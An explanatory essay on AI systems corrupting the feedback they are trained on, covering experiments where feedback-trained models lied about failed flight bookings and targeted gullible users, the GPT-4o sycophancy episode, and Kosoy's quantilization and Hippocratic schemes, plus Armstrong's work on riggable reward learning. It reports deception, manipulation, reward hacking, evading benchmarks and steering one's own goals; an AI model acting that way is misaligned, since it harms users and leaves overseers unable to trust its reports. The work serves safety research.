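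In one experiment, researchers repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training, to prefer responses that earned a thumbs-up over those that earned a thumbs-down. In one of four settings, the AI tries to book a flight for a user, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a bad rating when told about it. The trained AI learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In other settings, it encouraged drug use, played down the dangers of something the user was considering, or agreed with extreme political views.

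The original model had almost never behaved like this, except in some of the conversations about risky decisions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. Williams and colleagues found similar effects in larger models from another family, Gemma-2.

A later experiment in the setting where users discuss personal problems made only some users easy to manipulate. These users rewarded the AI for encouraging harmful behaviour, and their profiles suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the AI learned to recognise them and encourage harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

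The repair example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 98 of 100 users ignore an empty summary and keep working, so both their report and their true chance of success stay at 0.30. The other two believe the summary, and their report rises to 0.70 while their true chance falls to 0.25. The repair gives everyone 0.45.

| What the AI does | Average report | Average true chance |
|---|---|---|
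| Reassures everyone | 0.308 | 0.299 |
| Makes the repair for everyone | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Reassures the two trusting users and makes the repair for the rest | 0.455 | 0.446 |

An AI that has to treat everyone alike will make the repair. If it can tell the two groups apart, it does best by reassuring the trusting users, however few there are. A developer who looked only at averages would see the reports rise by 0.005 and could easily miss the harm.

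Standard tests did not reliably detect the manipulation either. Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on public benchmarks for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The scores often did not change, and when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the models scored no worse than before training.

The safeguards tested had mixed results. Adding safety-training examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, though it improved benchmark scores. Having a second model discard harmful conversations before training reduced the harm in some settings but backfired in the booking task. The AI stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

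How much this applies to real people depends on whether some of them give ratings as the simulated users did. Williams and colleagues consider that plausible for a small minority, although they call the simulated feedback in one setting unrealistic. Their main experiments also covered only one or two exchanges. They tried longer conversations, but the training was too unstable to increase the harmful behaviour much. A user with a repair to finish would talk to the AI for longer and eventually find out whether the repair worked.

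### User ratings in ChatGPT

Real users' ratings played a part in a failure at OpenAI in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, released on 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

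The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the chatbot's memory, and used more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

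Before release, a small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. OpenAI's standard evaluations also generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, partly because users had responded well. Users' responses are a poor check on a model trained with user ratings, since whatever inflates the ratings in training is likely to inflate them in the test as well.

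OpenAI's account gives no figures comparing users' ratings with how well the model served them, or showing how much each change contributed to the sycophancy. The case confirms that a developer can train on user feedback, see good results and release a worse product, but it does not establish how much of the damage the ratings caused.

Sycophancy can also have other causes. The evidence is mixed on whether it appears before any training on human feedback, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). One earlier study found sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict text, but a later attempt did not find it in OpenAI's models of that kind. The paper also cites a study of 11 models in which people's recorded preferences rewarded a form of sycophancy, so training on preferences could at least strengthen it. Another study measures sycophancy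 at different stages of training, and its title, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), shows that the question remains contested.

### Ratings compared with forecasts

None of these cases trained an AI on real people's stated probabilities of a later outcome. The two that trained on user feedback used ratings.

| Case | Who gave the reports | What they reported | Did the AI train on the reports? | Comparison with the truth |
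|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | 301 people | Probability that an answer was correct | No | Correct answers known |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 6,923 people | Mostly agreement with a policy | No | No true value |
| Wen and colleagues | 45 people | Confidence that an output was correct | No, on automatic substitutes | Correct answers known |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Thumbs up or down | Yes | Harmful behaviour measured |
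| OpenAI | ChatGPT users | Thumbs up or down | Yes, along with other signals | No figures published |

Forecasts might be harder to inflate than ratings. A user may give a thumbs-up to a false booking confirmation long before discovering that there is no ticket. But a user who reports a 0.70 chance of finishing a repair finds out at the deadline whether it worked, and may stop trusting the AI's summaries after several failures. People in these experiments had little opportunity to learn from results, because they saw only single answers or short conversations.

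But forecasts could also make training better at finding persuasive messages. A thumbs-up records only that the user was satisfied enough to give one, so it misses many small changes in opinion. If a slightly longer summary raises a reported probability from 0.45 to 0.48, the increase counts as reward, and training can push the AI toward longer summaries.

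## Staying close to what the user would have done

If any available action corrupts the report, an AI that always picks the action with the highest report will probably find it. A developer can limit the damage, even without knowing which action that is, by having the AI choose among actions the user might well have taken anyway, without selecting too strongly for high reports. Jessica Taylor proposed such a method, called quantilization, in 2016. Kosoy's scheme for learning from a user's reported chances of success is based on it.

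### Choosing from the best fraction

Quantilization needs a score for each action and a base policy, which says how likely each action would be if nobody were optimising. In the repair task, the base policy is the user's own way of working, and the score is the report that the AI expects the user to give afterwards. The AI then takes three steps:

1. It ranks the actions from the highest score to the lowest.
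2. It goes down the list until the actions it has passed account for a fraction φ of the base policy's probability.
3. It picks one of those actions at random, keeping their relative probabilities under the base policy.

With φ = 1 the AI imitates the user. As φ shrinks, it comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring action.

Suppose the base policy takes action *a* with probability b(*a*). If *a* is in the selected fraction, the AI takes it with probability b(*a*)/φ, because the selected actions had a combined probability of φ and now have a combined probability of 1. It never takes the others. No action therefore becomes more than 1/φ times as likely as before. If the actions that cause corruption have a total probability of ε under the base policy, adding them up gives

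P(corruption) ≤ ε/φ

If a user would cause corruption 1% of the time, an AI with φ = 0.2 would cause it at most 5% of the time. This limit holds even if nobody has identified or imagined the corrupting actions. The same reasoning applies to other kinds of harm. If the user's work would do an average of $100 of accidental damage, the AI's would do an average of at most $500.

To see how this affects the repair, suppose the user could spend the next hour in many ways, with true chances of success spread evenly between 20% and 40%. One hour in a hundred is corrupted. In that hour the user switches off the failing alarms, sees a clean screen and stops work, so the report is 100% but the true chance is 0. Left alone, the user has an average true chance of success of 0.99 × 30% = 29.7%.

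At φ = 0.2, the AI chooses from the 20 best-looking hours in every 100. One is the corrupted hour. The other 19 are the best of the 99 genuine hours and average a 38.1% chance of success, so the overall chance is 0.95 × 38.1% = 36.2%.

| φ | Chance of corruption | Average report | Average true chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the user alone) | 1% | 30.7% | 29.7% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 41.2% | 36.2% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 51.7% | 31.7% |
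| 0.02 | 50% | 69.9% | 19.9% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The reports keep rising as the AI becomes more selective, but the true chance peaks at about φ = 0.2. Below about φ = 0.04, the user would do better without the AI.

The limit on corruption also limits how often the AI can act on good ideas. If the user would find the real fault in one hour out of fifty, an AI with φ = 0.2 can repair it at most 10% of the time, even if it has located the fault.

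### How selective the AI should be

The best value of φ depends on how common corruption is, which a developer usually doesn't know. In the example, the best value would be about 0.06 if corrupted hours were ten times rarer and about 0.6 if they were ten times more common.

One way round this is to start with weak selection and strengthen it only until the AI does well enough. Kosoy, in *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, a running collection of research notes, calls this autocalibrating quantilized reinforcement learning. She designed it for tasks with a score that a program can compute, and she assumes that doing the task as intended takes less selection than any attack on the scoring. If so, the AI reaches its target before it becomes selective enough to favour an attack. Ordinary security work helps because it makes attacks harder without making the task harder.

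The target for the average report has to be one the AI can reach through honest work. In the repair example, an AI with a target of 40% would stop at φ ≈ 0.25, where the true chance is about 36%. With a target of 70%, it would go on to φ ≈ 0.02 and bring the true chance down to 20%.

Kosoy also suggests a decoy in case the assumption is false. Suppose the AI is meant to have no internet access. The developer offers it the maximum score for sending a harmless message to a particular address. Sending the message should be harder than doing the task but easier than carrying out a real attack. If the AI gets online, it sends the message, which alerts the developer. The AI then has nothing more to gain, so it acts at random. The decoy works only if the developer has judged its difficulty correctly, and only for attacks that begin with the same breach.

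### The Hippocratic principle

Kosoy's scheme for user reports sets φ differently, by working backwards from a standard that the AI has to meet. She calls this standard the Hippocratic principle: an AI shouldn't make things worse than they would have been if the user had carried on alone, judged by the user's own beliefs. In symbols, with small changes of notation, it requires that for every *T*

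E_{υ∼ζ} [ ( E_user[V_υ(*T*)] − E_AI[V_υ(*T*)] )⁺ ] ≤ δ

Here υ is a way the world might be, including what the user is like, and ζ is the AI's starting probabilities for these possibilities. *T* is the event at which someone measures the result, and it must be certain to happen eventually. V_υ(*T*) is how much the user values the situation at that point. The two inner averages assume, respectively, that the user acts alone and that the AI's policy is in charge. The symbol ⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero, and δ is a small tolerance.

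The ⁺ prevents the AI from offsetting a loss in one possible world with a gain in another. Suppose the AI assigns equal probability to two worlds, and the user alone has a 0.30 chance of success in each. A drastic reinstallation would raise this chance to 0.60 in one world and lower it to 0.10 in the other. The average would rise to 0.35, so an ordinary optimiser would reinstall. The Hippocratic calculation leaves out the gain and multiplies the 0.20 loss by its probability of one half, giving 0.10. This exceeds a tolerance of 0.01, so the AI may not reinstall.

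Requiring this for every *T* means the AI has to pass whenever someone measures. A commenter compared the principle to the existing idea that an AI shouldn't obstruct what people could otherwise achieve. Kosoy agreed that the two were similar and added that her version has to hold continuously, so that at any moment keeping the AI on is no worse than turning it off.

Kosoy argues for the principle by imagining someone who already has a Hippocratic AI and is deciding whether to run it or keep thinking about other designs. The principle implies that, from that person's point of view, running the AI is at least as good as continuing to think. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, treat the choice more as a trade-off. They ask when imperfect alignment is good enough to justify handing over a decision, and argue that rational delegation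 involves weighing the AI's misalignment against other considerations.

An AI can satisfy the principle by doing nothing and leaving every decision to the user. The AI in Kosoy's scheme therefore tries to achieve as much of what the user wants as it can while satisfying the principle. Kosoy uses quantilization to show that an AI can do this and still be useful, and she leaves open whether some other method would do better.

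### Shared controls

In this scheme, called Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, the AI and the user share one set of controls, such as a keyboard. At each step the AI either acts or delegates, letting the user act. Since both can take the same actions, the AI can learn the base policy by watching the user. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* contrasts this with a person and a robot cooking together, where their arms aren't interchangeable and both move at once.

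Sharing the controls makes "reassure" much less of a threat. The AI has no separate way to send messages, so it could produce the empty summary only by typing something the user might have typed, and few people write misleading progress reports to themselves. But the restriction also excludes most of what a chatbot does, because the user usually could not have written its answers. A developer could use a different base policy, such as the messages that trusted colleagues would write. The relevant ε would then be how often colleagues mislead the user, which an estimate of how the user would do alone doesn't include.

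Delegation comes from Kosoy's earlier work on delegative reinforcement learning, which deals with traps, states that permanently prevent an agent from getting close to the best possible score. Most guarantees for reinforcement learning assume either that there are no traps or that the agent can start again, because an agent normally learns which actions are bad by trying them. In delegative reinforcement learning, the user explores instead. Kosoy assumes that the user avoids traps and takes the best action at least some of the time. The AI keeps to actions it is fairly confident the user could take in the same situation, and it delegates less as it learns. Kosoy proved that, under these assumptions, the AI avoids traps and approaches the best possible performance.

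Kosoy counts attacks on the user and corrupted input channels as traps, so in principle the method covers inflated reports. Its weakness is that it assumes users never fall into traps themselves. Byrnes gives the example of a user who plays Russian roulette once and survives. An AI that had learned only what the user might do could sign them up for it again and again. The AI therefore needs a limit on how often it takes a risk, as well as a list of risks the user might take. Quantilization provides that limit if the AI knows roughly how big the user's own risk is.

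### The timeline report

The AI gets that figure from the user's timeline report. For the repair, with eight hours left, the user might report:

| Time from now | Succeeded | Failed | Still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| 4 hours | 0% | 4% | 96% |
| 8 hours (the deadline) | 30% | 70% | 0% |

These are the user's estimates for carrying on without the AI. Failure before the deadline means an event that makes success impossible, such as wiping the only backup. Kosoy also assumes that corruption counts as failure, whether someone has manipulated the user or hacked the input channel. The 1% in the top row therefore covers corruption in the next hour as well as visible disasters. If the user is well calibrated, ε is at most 0.01.

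The whole-task figure is no use here. The user expects to fail by the deadline with probability 0.70, so at φ = 0.2 the limit on corruption would be 0.70/0.2 = 3.5, which rules out nothing. Even if the AI rejected every plan that would end with the user reporting failure, most of the remaining plans could be corrupt, because the user's estimate allows for up to 70% corruption. This problem is common because people usually want help with tasks they expect to fail at, but they seldom expect to fail within the hour.

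The AI therefore assumes that it will control the keyboard for one hour and that the user will then carry on alone. It plans that hour by quantilizing over what the user might do in it. Its score is the chance of eventual success that the user will report at the end of the hour.

Kosoy says that the AI can then choose a φ that is guaranteed to improve matters, but she gives the argument only in outline. The repair example can fill it in. In the worst case, a corrupted hour has a report of 100% and a true chance of zero, so it inflates the average report by its own probability and no more. If uncorrupted reports are accurate, then

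average true chance ≥ average report − ε/φ

At φ = 0.2 the AI predicts an average report of 41.2%. Subtracting 5% leaves 36.2%, which is more than the 29.7% the user would achieve alone, so the AI can take over for the hour. At φ = 0.02 it predicts 69.9%, but subtracting 50% leaves only 19.9%, so it has to choose a larger φ or delegate. The AI needs only the predicted reports and the user's 1% to decide this, even if it doesn't know which hours are corrupt.

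An early summary of the scheme got this step wrong. In a comment below Kosoy's post, Byrnes supposed that the user was 99% sure of eventual success and inferred that the user's own policy would corrupt the report at most 1% of the time. Kosoy called the summary "about right", but replied that the timeline matters because users usually expect to fail at the tasks they need help with. Kosoy's original post had already used the reported chance of short-term failure. The summary now has a note that it wasn't entirely right, with a link to a better version. Byrnes's later *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* uses 99% as the chance of not failing within the next hour.

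The essay also replaces the ranking with a simpler procedure. The AI draws five samples from what the user might do in the next hour and takes the one with the best predicted report. It can take a corrupting action only if at least one of the five samples is corrupting, and the probability of that is at most 5 × 1% = 5%, the same limit as for φ = 0.2.

### Repeating the manoeuvre

After the hour, the user fills in a new timeline report. If it gives a higher chance of eventual success than before, the improvement is probably genuine, because the user is probably uncorrupted. If the user still doesn't expect to fail soon, the AI can carry out another manoeuvre.

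Suppose that each new hour again offers outcomes spread ten percentage points either side of the average, with one corrupted hour in a hundred. After four manoeuvres at φ = 0.2, the average true chance of success has risen from about 30% to 52%. But the chance that corruption has occurred along the way is 18.5%, almost five times the 3.9% for a user who works alone for four hours.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on Kosoy's assumption that corruption counts as failure. In the repair example, a misled user might lose little more than the repair. If the AI could do more harm with a corrupted user or a hacked channel than it would by failing at the task, the calculation would have to include that extra harm, and a rise from 3.9% to 18.5% might not be acceptable.

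A commenter objected that repetition weakens the guarantee. If the AI quantilizes once over the whole four hours at φ = 0.2, no sequence of actions becomes more than five times as likely. If it quantilizes four times, a sequence can become up to 5⁴ = 625 times as likely. The commenter imagined a powerful AI with a strong drive to turn off the stars until the universe is colder. It is forbidden to do anything that frightens people, so it approaches its goal through a series of steps that each look harmless.

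Kosoy replied that the AI in her scheme has no such goal. In each manoeuvre, it aims only at the user's evaluation at the end of that manoeuvre, and it starts afresh with the next one. The commenter accepted this but said that it "puts a lot of weight on these estimates".

That remark identifies the main risk in repetition. The guarantee treats each report as either corrupted or accurate, but beliefs can also drift. Suppose that small changes to how test results appear on screen push the user's estimate another three percentage points too high each hour. No single change is large enough to count as corruption, but an AI that selects for high reports will favour these changes, and after four hours the report is 12 points too high. A developer could count even a three-point error as corruption, but such errors are common in ordinary work, so ε would be large and ε/φ would no longer rule out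 much.

### Good moves that look bad

The commenter who gave the example of the stars also doubted that an AI could do much better than people if it can only pass through situations that people recognise as good. Chess programs beat human players partly by making moves that people misjudge. A program restricted to moves that people approve of might still beat every human player, but people would often approve of its moves for the wrong reasons. When the AI is a much better judge than the user, the user may have misunderstood many of the moves that both rate highly. The commenter argued that quantilization doesn't help if such misunderstandings are common, because it is designed for rare errors.

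Kosoy answers that users don't have to understand a move to evaluate it well. Someone who knows that a program found a move by searching every possible continuation knows the move is good, even if they can't see why. She models the user as good at both finding and judging plans, and the AI as having information that the user lacks. The commenter preferred this model to one where the user is good at judging plans and bad at finding them, but still wouldn't want an AI to rely on it when working out what a person values. Kosoy's answer also depends on the user knowing how the AI found the move, and a user who sees only a surprising command appear on the screen doesn't know that.

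Kosoy also describes how an AI using her scheme would play chess. On each cycle, the AI finds a short series of moves leading to a position that the user would rate highly but would need luck to reach alone. Repeating this throughout a game should produce much better play than the user's. She concedes that the AI wouldn't play as well as a program that simply tried to win, so an AI of this kind might not keep up with an unconstrained and dangerous one.

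### The cost in performance

The loss is greatest when success takes several unlikely steps in a row. Suppose the repair requires three commands, and the user has a 1% chance of typing each one in the hour when it is needed. The chance of all three is one in a million. An AI that quantilizes over the whole three hours at φ = 0.2 can raise this to at most five in a million.

Quantilizing separately over each hour can raise the repair's probability to 5% × 5% × 5%, or 125 in a million, but only if each command immediately improves the user's report. Otherwise the AI has no reason to select that command. A repair that looks worse until the last command therefore gains nothing from quantilizing over shorter periods. It would gain if the user rated the half-finished repair correctly, but to do that the user would already need to know that the plan was good.

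Another commenter asked whether sampling from the user's policy was too limiting. Kosoy agreed that it was and called this "the price of safety". She thinks a quantilizer will never follow some sequences of actions, even if the user could take each action in them, because the whole sequence is too unlikely. She suggests that an AI could do better with stronger assumptions, for instance that the user is roughly rational.

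How much the limit matters depends on the alternatives. *An AI alignment research agenda based on asymmetric debate* proposes building quantilizers that are only slightly better than people, and assumes that people cooperate to work out how to make more powerful AI safe. If nobody is racing to deploy an unconstrained system, a modest and reliable improvement may be enough. But a company whose ordinary AI agent could do the repair every time would need a strong reason to accept a 52% chance of success.

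### Users who misjudge the next hour

The guarantee is only as good as the user's estimate of near-term failure. In the repair example, the AI uses φ = 0.2 because the user has put the risk at 1%. If corruption is really more common, the results are:

| Real chance of corruption per hour | True chance, user alone | True chance, AI with φ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29.7% | 36.2% |
| 4% | 28.8% | 30.7% |
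| 10% | 27.0% | 19.4% |

The AI still helps when the real risk is four times what the user says, and does harm once the risk exceeds about 5%. The margin is this large because the potential gain is large. If the user's genuine hours had led to chances between 28% and 32%, both the potential gain and the margin would have been much smaller.

Users can learn from experience how often they wipe a backup. It is harder for them to learn how often they are misled, because they don't notice it at the time. A user who was misled during several past hours but never found out may report a risk of zero. If the AI takes that zero literally, it will conclude that there is no limit on how selective it can be. The developer could set a minimum value for ε, but would then be relying on their own guess about corruption. Handing control back to the user at intervals can show how accurate their forecasts are,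 though measuring a 1% risk takes hundreds of hours.

### Whether the predictor can be trusted

Everything so far assumes that the AI accurately predicts both what the user would do next and how the user would later rate the result. Small errors in predicting the user's actions are tolerable. If the AI overestimates the probability of corrupting actions by one percentage point, and so samples them 2% of the time instead of 1%, the limit at φ = 0.2 doubles from 5% to 10%. A developer who can bound the errors can account for them in the guarantee.

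Byrnes agrees that the system would be safe if both predictions were accurate enough, but he doubts that anyone can prove they are. The AI can learn to make both in the ordinary way, since it eventually sees what the user did and reported, but Byrnes expects that some predictions will require it to plan its own thinking. For example, if the user is about to type a new idea into an essay on AI safety, the AI has to anticipate where the idea leads in order to predict how the user will later feel about it. To do that, it would have to decide which questions to pursue and which concepts to develop. A system that plans can have aims of its own, and these might not include accurate prediction. Researchers call this the inner alignment problem.

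The quantilizer does not protect against this, because it uses both predictions without checking them. A predictor optimizing to get a particular command typed could falsely predict that the user was quite likely to type it and would be delighted with the result.

Kosoy and Byrnes disagree about how to rule this out. Kosoy wants to prove a limit on how much worse an algorithm performs than the best possible one. A predictor that sacrificed accuracy to pursue its own aims would exceed that limit, so a proof would rule out such failures without anyone having to consider them one by one. She makes a similar argument about an AI resisting being modified or switched off. The AI would need a strategy that stays close to what the user would have done and ends with a favourable report, and she thinks such a strategy is unlikely to exist.

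Byrnes finds this suspiciously easy. He can't point to a flaw in the argument, but whenever he considers a realistic design for a powerful AI, making it accept correction seems very hard. He expects that nobody will be able to prove the performance limit for such designs without first solving the inner alignment problem directly. In reply, Kosoy compares her approach to cryptography, where a proof that a code is secure covers every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of, if its assumptions hold. She doesn't think this is easy, because finding the proof takes a lot of work and some of the assumptions remain unproven.

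The comparison shows what her guarantee would achieve, but not whether anyone can obtain it for the systems companies build. In the same exchange, Kosoy says that researchers can prove little about deep Q-learning, a standard method that uses neural networks, because they understand deep learning poorly. Large language models are also deep neural networks, so a developer who used one as the predictor would have only test results to show that it was accurate. A predictor with its own aims might do well on those tests and give inaccurate predictions only when it mattered.

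The guarantee also covers only what the AI does through the shared controls. An AI that behaved like the user at the keyboard could still exploit a fault in its operating system to send messages by another route. Kosoy suggests preventing this by running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, so that the AI can't make sense of the machine it runs on. Byrnes notes that this is extremely inefficient.

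## When the AI chooses the questions

With a timeline report, every user answers the same question, whether or not the answer would change what the AI does. An AI that chose its own questions could ask about what it is unsure of.

Suppose the AI knows of two repairs. The slow one is worth 0.45 to the user. The quick one deletes some old records, so it is worth 0.60 if the user doesn't need them and 0.20 if they do, and the AI considers these equally likely. Without asking, the AI does best with the slow repair, because the quick one is worth only 0.40 on average. If it asks about the records first, it can choose the quick repair when the user doesn't need them and the slow one when they do, for an average of 0.525. The question is worth the difference, 0.075, to the user. A question is worth nothing if the AI would choose the same repair whatever the answer.

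But asking a question can also change the answer. The user may start to care about the old records only when the AI brings them up. One question can also affect the answer to the next. White, Pothos and Jarrett describe this effect in *The cost of asking*, where people see two things in a row, one pleasant and one unpleasant. Evaluating the first biases their judgement of the second. An AI that chooses which questions to ask, and in what order, therefore has some control over the answers it learns from.

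### Dialogic reinforcement learning

Kosoy has outlined a scheme called dialogic reinforcement learning, in which the AI chooses what to ask the user. The AI writes each question in a formal language, so that the meaning is exact, and annotates it in plain language for the user. It can ask for the probability of a statement or the expected value of a quantity. The formal language describes how the world works, what the user values, and anything that might manipulate the user or corrupt the information they provide. It also describes the conversation, including how the user responds to questions.

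In the repair example, the AI might write

P(running at deadline ∧ no records lost | AI's policy = π₁)

and add the annotation "How likely is it that the system will be running at the deadline with no records lost, if I reinstall the database now?" The user accepts, rejects or grades the annotation as a translation of the formula, and then answers the question if they can.

Most users can't read the formula, so they need help to judge the translation. Suppose "records" in the formula means only those on the main disk, but the user thinks it also includes the backup. They might answer 0.40 when they would have answered 0.55 if they had understood the formula. Kosoy's remedy comes from debate, a technique in which AI systems argue opposing sides of a question for a human judge. The AI has to try to refute its own annotation in a second text. Here, a good refutation would point out that the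 formula ignores the backup.

The user and the AI build a shared vocabulary in stages. Once the user has accepted a definition of "lost", the AI can use it to define "safe repair". The user can also question the AI, which then translates the question into the formal language and argues for and against its own translation. Kosoy sees a danger in the user's questions too, because a detailed answer about a possible future could expose the user to something manipulative in that future. She suggests keeping answers short, or letting the AI withhold details and warn the user that it has done so.

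Some actions can't be undone. If reinstalling the database takes three hours and wipes the disk, the AI has to start at least three hours before the deadline. If it asks for permission much earlier than that, the user loses time to think. In Kosoy's scheme, the AI asks for a committed answer when it has to decide, and explains what the user would gain and lose with each answer. If the user has second thoughts later, the AI can't restore the wiped disk, but it should do as well as it can from there.

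Kosoy adds a question that needs no annotation, which is roughly whether all the AI's assumptions are wrong and it should shut down. The AI shuts down as soon as it considers it likely enough that the user, if uncorrupted, would eventually say yes. She acknowledges that this doesn't help if the user would say yes only after a catastrophe.

### How hard it is to find a harmful question

To guard against manipulative questions, Kosoy has the AI quantilize, which means picking a question at random from the most useful fraction. This depends on her key assumption that finding a useful question takes far less search than finding a harmful one.

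Suppose that one question in 100 is useful and one in a million would manipulate the user. If the AI picks from the top 1% of questions, each question it asks has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being manipulative, and the chance that any of 100 questions is manipulative is at most 1%. Now suppose the assumption is false, so that one question in 10,000 is useful and one in 1,000 is manipulative. An AI that picks from the top 1% will ask a useful question at most 1% of the time, but may ask a manipulative one up to 10% of the time. Making it more selective doesn't help, because if it picks from the top 0.1%, every question it asks could be manipulative.

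The assumption is more plausible for drastic manipulation than for mild influence. Questions that would make a user hand over all their passwords may be very rare, but anyone can write a leading question such as "Now that the alarms have stopped, how likely is the repair to hold?" In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, a longer explanation alone raised people's estimates. Quantilization can't exclude influence that is common among ordinary questions. Kosoy expects the AI to learn which questions are corrupting and avoid them, but a slightly inflated answer looks much like an honest one.

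The refutations also have a limit. Kosoy points out that an AI can become certain how a user would answer a question, but it can't become certain that no counter-argument would change the answer. She gives this as a reason to doubt that a scheme relying on debate can guarantee safety in the worst case.

She called her description of the scheme preliminary and posed a simplified version as a problem for other researchers. In that version, each question returns a number, returns nothing, or ends the game with a reward of zero. The problem is to find an algorithm that asks few questions but does almost as well as if it had known the user's beliefs from the start, or to prove that no such algorithm exists.

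### Users who change their minds

Kosoy doesn't assume that users always have a clear and stable answer. If a user can't answer some questions, she suggests judging the AI against one that knows every answer it could have obtained, rather than one that knows everything the user believes.

If a user's answers contradict each other, the AI explains the contradiction and asks the user to resolve it. Suppose the user gives a 0.50 chance that the system will be running at the deadline, 0.30 that it will be running with all records intact, and 0.40 that it will be running with some records lost. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 0.70. The user could correct any of the three, and the AI's explanation may influence which one they choose.

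If a user changes an answer, the AI believes the later one. This is sensible when the user has learned something, but it also means the AI believes the reassured user's 0.70 over their earlier 0.30. Kosoy's refinement treats the user at each moment as a separate player in a game, with their own beliefs and values. The AI judges each action by what the user believes and wants at the time, including how they expect their beliefs to change. Before reading anything, a user probably expects the test logs to make their estimate more accurate, and doesn't expect this of an empty summary. So the AI has a reason to show them the logs and no reason to write the summary.

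Users can also be unsure what they value. Kosoy's model distinguishes between a user learning more about their values and those values changing, and it gives the AI an incentive to encourage the first and avoid the second. The model also removes the need for the special rule about committed answers, because the AI can use the user's opinion about whether waiting would improve their judgement.

Kosoy notes that this works only if the AI can model the user's beliefs accurately. An AI with a poor model could be able to cause a catastrophe but unable to tell that it should avoid one. She therefore adds a second requirement, similar to the Hippocratic principle but measured against a safe baseline policy, such as doing nothing.

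Some users have no settled beliefs, and would give different answers if the AI asked the same ordinary questions in a different order. Kosoy argues that if several interpretations of a user's beliefs are equally plausible, the AI can learn any of them. That is reasonable if the order of the questions is random, but an AI that chooses the order could steer the user toward the interpretation that is easiest to satisfy.

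### Rigging and influence

Armstrong and colleagues study this kind of steering in a mathematical model. In the model, an AI interacts with the world and then infers which reward function, or goal, it should have been pursuing. The learning process is the rule that turns the AI's history of actions and observations into probabilities for the possible goals.

A learning process is riggable if the AI can change the goal it expects to learn, averaged over everything that might happen, by choosing a different policy, and unriggable if it can't. In an uninfluenceable process, the AI's actions can reveal the right goal but not alter it. In symbols, this means that

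P(R | *h*) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | *h*)

where R is a goal, *h* is the history, and the sum runs over the possible worlds μ. The AI's questions help it find out which world it is in, and the world determines the goal.

In the main example, a child is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child can ask either their mother or their father, and treats the answer as final. Succeeding as a banker is easier, so it is worth 10 if banking is the goal, while succeeding as a doctor is worth 1 if medicine is the goal. The type of learning process depends on what the child knows in advance:

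| What the child knows in advance | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

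In the last row, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. This is less obvious in the middle row, because both questions have the same average. But if the mother favours banking and the father favours medicine, the child's choice of whom to ask determines which career is the right goal, because no fact about the world settles it.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the middle row shows that some unriggable processes can be influenced. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that gives the same average goal after every history. The two processes therefore lead to the same best behaviour, but the counterpart's goals can be strange. In the middle row, if both parents would say "banker", the counterpart's goal is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the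 doctor's.

Armstrong and colleagues tested how these processes affect behaviour by training agents on a small grid, with the parents, a pile of money (for the banker) and a stethoscope (for the doctor) in different squares. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. An agent that hadn't asked anyone gave each goal a weight of one half. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct, and compared the agents with others that always went by what she would say.

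| What the parents will say | What the agent learned to do | Reward the agent expected | Reward by the mother's answer | Reward of the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | Ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

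In the first case, the agent already knew the answer but had to ask before it could count banking as its goal. In the second, it avoided a question because it knew the answer would be unfavorable. An AI doing the repair could behave in the same ways. If it knew the user would say yes to both "Is it enough if the system runs until tomorrow?" and "Do you want the cause of the fault removed?", it could ask only the first question and make a temporary patch.

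*Reward function learning*, a more informal treatment of the same ideas, warns that learning from human feedback is generally riggable, because the AI's actions affect the feedback. It suggests developers might accept a little rigging in return for other benefits. An uninfluenceable process may still be useless. For example, a process that never learns anything is uninfluenceable, and so is one that finds out what the adult wants and does the opposite.

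### Whether an AI can expect to change its own mind

A reader of Armstrong's work objected that a well-designed AI would have no reason to ask leading questions. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains the rule that keeps a fully informed user from being fooled on average, and the reader applied that rule to the AI's own beliefs about what the user wants.

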